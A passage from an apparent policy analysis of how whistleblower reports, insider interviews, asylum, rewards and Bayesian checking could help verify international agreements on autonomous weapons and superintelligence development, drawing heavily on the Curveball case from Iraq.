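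The government might leave the people who know about the breach off the list. For an AI project, Baker and colleagues would compare the list with publications and social media, and check whether the visitors have the knowledge their jobs require and whether their number is normal for such work. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254, so a list of 30 would look suspicious. Engineers on a secret weapon rarely publish, so the verifier would rely mostly on the other visitors to mention an absent colleague.

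An employee may also know something important without realising it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read the parts of their government's declaration that concern their own work. The government would load the text onto a computer in the room, and a representative of each side would watch the computer without being able to see its screen. The verifier would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The verifier could use it to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the government submitted elsewhere. A tester who read that the drones ran version 4.2 could then say that she had installed version 4.3.

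The verifier can also learn from people who want to conceal the breach. If it asks ten engineers separately how they test the approval step, those who invent an answer may contradict each other or the test records. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make these interviews more reliable, but they advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers to check that they had stopped forbidden work, and a researcher's home state could oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". Few researchers would reveal a breach while an official from their own government was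 listening.

Baker and colleagues propose a less damaging way to protect the state's secrets. The two sides would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask and what employees may disclose, with computer code and AI models off limits. If an interviewer pressed for more, the employee could tell his government afterwards, which would give the government a check on the interviewer without putting an official in the room.

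### How forty interviews can hide one informant

Suppose 40 engineers each visit the verifier's office for half an hour every three months, and one of them reveals the update. The government sees 40 visits of the same length. If it has no other clue, it must give each engineer a 2.5 per cent chance of being the source. Baker and colleagues suggest equal-length visits because a longer stay could give an informant away.

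In 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq had to ask each scientist to accept a private interview, so anyone who agreed stood out from those who had refused. If interviews are compulsory, no one can judge a person's loyalty by whether they attend. Routine interviews also make it harder for an engineer to leave reporting to a colleague, since an engineer who is asked directly about the approval step must answer, evade the question or lie.

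The cover protects the source less if few of the visitors know about the breach. If six of the 40 know, each of the six has about a 17 per cent chance of being the source. The verifier can also expose the source by acting too quickly, for instance by turning up the next morning and asking for a file that only one engineer could have mentioned. Asking for that file among many others at the next routine inspection would be safer, though the delay could matter if the drones were already in combat.

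Anonymity also wouldn't stop a government from punishing the whole team. The government could also question everyone after each visit, or order them to carry hidden recorders. The verifier can search visitors for recorders, but it can't prevent them from being questioned at home.

Repeated interviews would help more if people changed their minds between them. Suppose each of the six has a 2 per cent chance of telling the truth in any interview, an invented figure. Interviewed every three months for three years, they would give 72 interviews. If each interview were a fresh decision, the chance that at least one revealed the breach would be about 77 per cent. If everyone made up their mind before the first interview and never changed it, the chance would stay at 11 per cent. Someone who has lied once has a reason to repeat the lie, so the chance may be closer to 11 per cent. But a quarrel with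 a superior or an attack that kills civilians could change a person's mind, and the next interview would come within three months.

Interviewing researchers at the top AI companies regularly would be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them. Four half-hour interviews a year with each would take 10,000 hours, which about 13 interviewers could cover by working four hours a day for 200 days. Covering the suppliers would be much harder, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the main chip and equipment companies employ about a million people.

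### Getting a family out

An informant may need to leave the country if his government identifies him. The whistleblower article in the draft superintelligence treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith give credible information about a violation, as well as their relatives and close associates. The parties would have to offer them asylum and documents for safe travel. Secrecy agreements that forbade such reports would have no force. Retaliating against informants or revealing their identities without authority would violate the treaty, and the treaty's council could respond with extra monitoring, sanctions or an order to give up AI hardware.

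Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear treaties have no equivalent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its international inspections do not protect an informant from his own government. They cite American precedents for asylum. A 1949 law let the United States admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They also suggest using the 1951 Refugee Convention, but think it may need an amendment clarifying that reporting a violation counts as a ground for persecution. Without one, the home state could say it was merely prosecuting a leak.

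The convention also protects only people who have already left their country. Pasechnik met this condition by defecting during a business trip to France. A safe-travel document is useful only if border guards respect it, and a government whose secret has just been exposed has a strong reason to stop the insider's family at the airport.

A Korean War case suggests how much a means of escape can matter. In April 1953 the United States offered $50,000 to any pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter, and another $50,000 to the first who did. That September the North Korean pilot No Kum-sok landed one near Seoul and received $100,000, but he said he had never heard of the offer. He had wanted for years to live in America, he had an aircraft, and his mother had already reached the South. He later heard that the North had executed some of his comrades. The case shows that a reward can't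 persuade people who never hear of it, though one case can't establish that money is ineffective.

In Iraq, the Security Council tried to protect scientists' relatives by letting them come along to interviews abroad. On 7 March 2003 Blix, the chief inspector, said he intended to request such interviews shortly. The invasion began less than two weeks later, so nobody learned whether Iraq would have let the families go or whether the scientists would have talked.

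Routine interviews abroad would be expensive if every engineer brought a spouse and children. A treaty could provide for regular visits to a local office and also let the verifier summon a few people, chosen partly at random, to a neutral country with their families. The random choices would hide a request that came from an informant.

### When the report reaches the accused

The draft superintelligence treaty could expose informants to the governments they report on, and asylum can't fix that. The treaty's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so that each can check compliance for itself. But the whistleblower article requires the same body to protect informants' identities. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret training run, China's verification staff would receive the report. Even with his name removed, the details could identify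 him if only a few people knew them.

The United States and China would also be the first members of the treaty's council, which can order an inspection of a suspected site only by consensus. Either government could therefore read the accusation against it and block the inspection. The draft allows the other government to investigate with its own intelligence services and, in serious cases, to act alone. An informant who understood these rules might prefer to approach a foreign embassy.

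An agreement could avoid both problems fairly simply. A small office with no staff from the accused state could hold the original reports and pass on only a request to inspect, and the accused state would have no vote on that request. However, powerful states may well have insisted on consensus and full access as conditions for joining, and Scher and colleagues say they designed the treaty around the power of these two states.

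### Why fraud rewards don't transfer easily

The False Claims Act and the SEC's programme both pay whistleblowers from money recovered in fraud cases. When an air force removes human approval from a drone, there is no money to recover, so a treaty body would need its own reward fund from member states. Even a $10 million award would be tiny beside a defence budget. However, the accused state could prevent the informant from earning the award.

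Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, to discourage invented ones. The SEC can confirm a tip by demanding documents, and a court will enforce the demand. But a state in breach controls its own courts and could reinstall the old software before inspectors arrived, leaving a truthful informant with nothing. The treaty could also provide for payment when a state refused an inspection, but then a liar could profit whenever a state refused for legitimate secrecy reasons.

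Even in fraud cases, whistleblowers who provide useful help may not be paid. One whose help substantially advanced an investigation received nothing in fiscal 2025 because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the violator.

Rewards should work better for staff at AI companies in countries with independent courts, but existing AI laws provide little money for them. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework. A 30 per cent reward would be $300,000, less than a fifth of the equity that Kokotajlo was prepared to lose at OpenAI. An exact copy of the SEC's reward rule would pay nothing for a single violation, because the rule requires sanctions above $1 million. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no fines that could fund a reward.

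A report of fraud against investors could bring far more, and the SEC also acts against employers who obstruct such reports. An SEC rule forbids companies to use secrecy agreements or other means to stop people from contacting the regulator, and Mondaq counts a record 11 cases under that rule in fiscal 2024. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements had broken the rule, according to The Washington Post.

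Rewards and secure channels work better together. Suppose an engineer who reports has a 50 per cent chance of being identified by her company, and would lose $2 million in shares and future pay if she were. Her expected loss is $1 million. If she has a 20 per cent chance of receiving an award of $1.25 million, about the SEC's average in fiscal 2025, her expected gain is only $250,000. If a secure channel cut the chance of identification to 10 per cent, her expected loss would fall to $200,000, which is less than her expected gain.

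This arithmetic doesn't work for an officer who faces life imprisonment or whose children remain within his government's reach. No realistic award would compensate him, so treaty members should focus on hiding him and getting his family out. A reward could still support people who have had to abandon their careers and homes. Payments should start when they arrive, without waiting for the verifier to prove the case.

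### Is this licensed espionage?

Governments may object that such a treaty would let a rival question their weapons engineers in private and offer them a new life abroad, which is much how intelligence services recruit agents. Even Scher and colleagues left payment out of their whistleblower article. They write in their notes that states could add it, but that it might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

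The fear has some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An interviewer who learned which engineers were unhappy or in debt could pass their names to his own country's spies, even if all his questions about the drone were proper.

The usual reply is that both sides would accept the same exposure because each wants to see what the other is doing. As a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in their 1972 treaty on missile defences not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of checking compliance. They in effect agreed to tolerate a form of spying, because neither would have trusted the treaty without it. Baker and colleagues add that states may regard a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate and cooperate with it,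 which they would never do with espionage. For example, they could let staff meet the verifier in private.

Whistleblowing differs from satellite monitoring in two ways. It requires people to choose between their government and a foreign body, and it would probably expose one side more than the other. The two superpowers could photograph each other about equally well, but insiders in an open state are likely to speak more freely than those in a closed one, even under the same rules. Compulsory interviews would narrow this gap, because the same number of people on each side would have to attend, but frightened engineers would still say less than confident ones.

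States could reduce the risk of espionage by keeping the questions narrow. An interviewer could ask each engineer only whether any version of the software now in service can release a weapon without human approval. A yes or no would reveal nothing about the drone's range, its sensors or how it recognises targets. Staff from a third country could ask the question, so that the rival's intelligence service would have no chance to assess the engineers. A government that was keeping its promise would lose little by letting 40 engineers answer. Its remaining worry would be whether the other side's engineers had been free to say yes.

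## How can a verifier tell a true report from a false one?

Suppose an engineer tells an inspectorate that her country's drones can fire without human approval. She may be right, she may have misread the code, or she may be lying to win asylum. If the inspectorate believes her too easily, it could accuse an honest state, but if it dismisses her, a real breach could continue. The best-documented case of believing an informant too easily is that of an Iraqi whom intelligence services code-named Curveball.

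### The man who invented mobile germ laboratories

Rafid al-Janabi, a chemical engineer, told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq had been making biological weapons in mobile laboratories since the 1990s to evade inspectors. He said one laboratory had begun production as early as 1997 and that he was present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The fullest account of what followed is the *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong.

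Several organisations vouched for al-Janabi, but none had checked him properly. The BND would not let the Americans question him and passed on its own records of his interviews. The Pentagon's human-intelligence service turned these into almost 100 reports, but thought that judging his credibility was the analysts' job. The CIA's analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They were impressed by its detail, and American contractors who replicated his design found that "it works". The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* notes that nobody has explained exactly what this replication involved. Even a perfect replica would have shown only that Iraq could build such a laboratory. Al-Janabi told The Guardian (2011) that any engineer trained in the field could have answered the BND's questions.

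The commission traced a series of warnings that reached the CIA before the invasion.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American who met al-Janabi found that he spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none, and that he seemed hungover | Analysts discounted the concerns |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
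| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | It still officially backed his reports |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official privately told a CIA division chief that al-Janabi might be a fabricator | The division chief passed this on, but didn't know how much depended on this one source |
| December 2002 | A CIA manager argued that nobody had vetted him | An analyst who defended his reports won the argument |
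| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that nobody could verify his information | The government used it publicly nine days later |

In mid-2000, BND officers interviewed al-Janabi's former boss, Bassil Latif, who denied that the mobile laboratories existed. According to the Deccan Herald, he also denied that the fatal accident had happened. Musings on Iraq (2011), a blog, reports that the BND told German leaders of its reservations about al-Janabi but kept paying him and using him as a source.

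In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that the information about the laboratories came from "an eyewitness", as quoted in The World's *Informant who lied about WMDs goes public* (2013).

After the invasion, American investigators spoke to the people who had supposedly designed the laboratories, and none knew al-Janabi. His former supervisors said their office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the alleged accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall, and the CIA withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he admitted he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The CIA had guessed he wanted permanent asylum.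 An informant who approaches a treaty body could have either motive.

In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the main judgements about Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The commission blamed poor checking and strong assumptions, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis. It found no sign that anyone had told Powell about the doubts. Officers said they had warned the CIA's director and his deputy, but neither man remembered this.

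Some evidence suggests that doubts were unwelcome. The day before Powell's speech, a CIA official wrote that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned his reliability. This is consistent with the commission's finding, because officials who think they know what their leaders want can ignore a warning without being told to.

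### How much does one report prove?

Even a fairly reliable reporting system can produce more false reports than true ones if breaches are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 sites are in breach, that each site in breach has a 30 per cent chance of producing a report in a given year, and that each honest site has a 2 per cent chance of producing a false one. On average, the 100 sites in breach would produce 30 true reports a year, and the 9,900 honest sites would produce 198 false ones.

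| | Sites in breach | Honest sites | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Sites with one report | 30 | 198 | 13% |
| Sites with a second, independent report | 9 | About 4 | 69% |

The first report makes a breach 13 times as likely as before, but the site is still probably honest. Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting sites:

P(breach, given a report) = (0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.13.

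The numerator is the chance that a site is in breach and produces a report. The denominator is the chance that a site produces a report at all, whether true or false.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the verifier had at first thought a breach as likely as not, the same report would have raised the probability to 94 per cent. American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 war, and by 2002 they presumed that Iraq was hiding more. That presumption meant even a weak source could make them very confident. It also made it easier to discount true information, such as the defector Hussein Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

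The verifier also has to count evidence against a breach. Suppose the verifier searches the site after the first report, and a search would find a real breach 40 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a breach falls from 13 to about 8 per cent. A failed search may lower the probability only slightly, but it can't raise it. Yet a CIA memorandum argued that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". By that reasoning, finding a laboratory and failing to find one would both confirm the theory, so no search could have shown that it was wrong.

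### When two reports share a source

The probability rises to 69 per cent only if the second report is independent of the first. If the second informant is only repeating what the first one said, the probability stays at 13 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance of such copying lowers the probability after two reports from 69 per cent to about 32 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to 16 per cent.

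In 2002 the American agencies thought that three other informants, each with one report, had corroborated al-Janabi's story. The Pentagon had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. In their joint estimate, the agencies attributed the information about the laboratories to multiple sources, without telling readers that nearly all of it came from al-Janabi. Another of the three informants took back his claim in October 2003.

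A verifier therefore has to ask each informant how they learned what they are reporting. Two engineers who both heard about an update from the same manager count as one source, as do two governments that rely on the same agent. This could have happened with Natanz if Israel was the source of the exile group's information.

Reports can also depend on each other even when nobody has copied anything. Pei and Strulovici (2018), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, ask how the number of potential reporters affects what their unverifiable reports reveal. An insider who fears being the only accuser may wait until she expects others to come forward. Several reports may then arrive in one week because insiders expected others to report, rather than because each had separately seen a breach.

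### From a report to evidence

A verifier should first check whether the informant was in a position to know. Al-Janabi's employment dates and travel records would have revealed the problem, although American investigators could not easily get them before the invasion. For the drone engineer, a verifier could ask which team she worked in, what she could open on its computers and when she last used the software. It should also ask about her motive, but a bad motive doesn't make a report false, since someone who wants asylum may have a true story to offer in exchange.

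The verifier should next look for documents, such as the order for the update, the test results or a copy of the code. If the insider has none, she may know where they are and what they are called, so the verifier can ask for specific ones. Her account should also lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. If she says the team tested the new mode on 12 May, the range should have been in use that day and the drones' maintenance records should show a new software version soon afterwards. The wall in the satellite pictures contradicted a prediction of this kind, and the analysts explained it away.

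A verifier can independently check an informant's report against a state's purchases, but purchases can mislead too. Most American agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared in 1996. According to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a friendly source leaked CIA correspondence to the International Atomic Energy Agency showing that the CIA knew about the match. Because insiders can also expose false accusations, as this one did, a reporting channel should accept evidence that a suspected state is innocent.

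If the report survives these checks, the verifier can request an inspection. By 7 March 2003, inspectors in Iraq had visited declared and undeclared sites without finding banned activity, and they were still discussing how to check vehicles on the roads at random. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* mentions allegations that governments had not given the inspectors all the intelligence they could have acted on. It suggests that judgements of Iraq's compliance may have rested less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked. A treaty could reduce this danger by stating what evidence justifies an inspection and what evidence justifies a finding of breach. The threshold for an inspection should be much lower, because an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than a false accusation. For example, a probability of 13 per cent may justify inspecting a site but not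 accusing its owner.

### How could anyone prove who took a decision?

Unlike a centrifuge, a decision leaves inspectors only records and memories to examine. To check a claim that a drone chose its own target, a verifier could compare the time of the operator's approval with the time the weapon fired. If the weapon fired first, the approval can't have caused the shot. Staff rosters and door records might also show that the officer whose name appears on 60 approvals was on leave that day.

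Nominal approval requires different evidence, because the officer really did press the button. A verifier could check how often he rejects targets. Suppose the system wrongly identifies 10 per cent of its targets and a careful reviewer would catch half of those errors. That reviewer would reject about one target in 20 and would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of approving 100 in a row. An officer who has approved thousands without rejecting any is almost certainly not checking them that carefully. But officers who know that a verifier counts rejections can reject a few targets at random to appear careful.

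The informant or the accused state can also forge records. In October 2002 the United States obtained documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. When the atomic agency received copies, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. The signatures were fake, officials had the wrong titles, and one document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had not assessed the documents' authenticity before President Bush spoke about Iraq and African uranium in his January 2003 State of the Union address.

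A government that alters its own logs would make fewer such mistakes, since it has the right software, staff lists and calendar. To guard against this, every state could give the verifier a cryptographic hash, or short identifying code, of its logs each day without sharing the logs. If an informant later supplies a log that matches the code, the verifier knows that it is the one the state recorded at the time and that the state has altered any different version it produces.

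But a hash can't show that the log was true when the computer wrote it. If the drone's software enters the operator's name automatically, the false entry will still match its hash. The verifier would then need the program that writes the log, or a witness who can explain how it works. Testimony and records are most useful together here, because the engineer can point out which entry is false and the verifier can use the log to count how often it appears.

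### How acting on a report can expose its author

A verifier has to ask questions to check a report, and those questions can reveal who talked. Secrecy protects the informant but also makes a lie harder to discover. The BND kept al-Janabi away from the Americans. CIA officers warned in January 2003 that Iraq would kill relatives he had left behind if it identified him, so there was reason for caution, but the secrecy also helped his story survive for four years.

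*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a related problem as a game with three players. For a human-control commitment, the players would be a verifier who wants to inspect sites that are in breach, an insider who knows whether there is a breach, and a violator who can threaten the insider. The violator can't see the insider's report but can see whether inspectors arrive.

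If the verifier inspects after every report and at no other time, an inspection proves that somebody talked. The violator can tell the insider, "If inspectors come, I will punish you." If the insider believes this and stays silent, no inspectors come and the violator never has to carry out the threat. By responding so readily to reports, the verifier makes the threat more effective and can stop people reporting altogether.

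Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the verifier must make its actions a less reliable sign that someone has reported. Suppose it inspects 20 per cent of sites without a report and 60 per cent of those with one, and the violator initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the insider will report. By Bayes' rule, an inspection raises his estimate to only 25 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if the verifier inspected every site with a report and no others. If he punishes the insider after every inspection anyway, her risk is 20 per cent if she stays silent and 60 per cent if she reports. Reporting therefore adds 40 percentage points to her risk instead of 100, and the violator will sometimes punish a loyal employee, which harms him too.

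To provide this protection, the verifier must leave 40 per cent of reports without follow-up that year, some of them true, and inspect many honest sites. With 10,000 sites, inspecting a fifth of those without reports would mean nearly 2,000 inspections a year, which may be more than any treaty body could afford. The verifier could use cheaper checks, such as requesting a random day's logs, and save full inspections for sites where the logs look odd.

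Random checks also help the verifier interpret a lack of reports. A year without reports could mean that there were no breaches or that insiders were afraid to report them. If random checks find unreported breaches, insiders were probably afraid to speak up or didn't know about them. Over time, the checks would also let the verifier estimate from real data the figures invented for the Bayes example, including how often a breach leads to a report.

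The theory assumes a violator who reasons carefully and an insider who understands the verifier's policy. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, set out to study the question with data on random audits. She suggested that audits might encourage whistleblowers by giving them plausible deniability and by making them more likely to be heard. The second effect would help even an insider who had nothing to fear.

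### Deliberate floods of false reports

A state planning a breach could also attack the reporting system by flooding it with false reports. Suppose the verifier in the Bayes example can inspect 200 sites a year and receives 228 first reports, 30 of them true. If it chooses among them at random, it will find about 26 breaches. If a government then arranges 2,000 more false reports about honest sites, the same 200 inspections will find only about three breaches.

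Rotblat foresaw that a government or a terrorist group might flood the system with false reports to discredit it. His proposal to ignore anonymous reports would work well against a crude flood. Suppose that all 2,000 fakes are anonymous, as are 20 of the 30 true reports and 150 of the 198 ordinary false ones. Ignoring the anonymous reports leaves 58 signed ones, which the verifier can check in full, and it finds ten breaches instead of three. In a year without a flood, however, the same rule would reduce the number of breaches found from 26 to ten, because the verifier would also ignore true reports from frightened insiders.

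Rotblat compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which he thought communities were learning to handle. Even when a caller won't give a name, the police check whether the warning contains details that only someone involved would know.

A government could also defeat the rule by telling loyal employees to sign false reports. Their names and jobs would be real, so they could pass the good-faith check Rotblat wanted. His suggested penalties for deliberate lies wouldn't deter them if their government had ordered the lies and controlled the courts. Those penalties might frighten an honest engineer who wasn't quite sure what she had seen.

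The verifier would do better to rank reports by what it can check. A message that gives a software version and the name of a test file should come before one that only accuses a factory of cheating, whether or not either is signed. Al-Janabi's reports showed that detail alone is not enough, so the verifier should test one or two of the details before it commits an inspection team. Cryptographic group signatures could also help, because they let the verifier confirm that a message came from one of 40 registered engineers without learning which one. Outsiders could no longer flood the channel, although the government could still order the engineers to send false reports or hand over their keys.

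A sudden rush of vague accusations is itself a reason to look more closely at the country they come from. The verifier could move some inspectors from reported sites to sites chosen at random, since false reports can't influence that choice.
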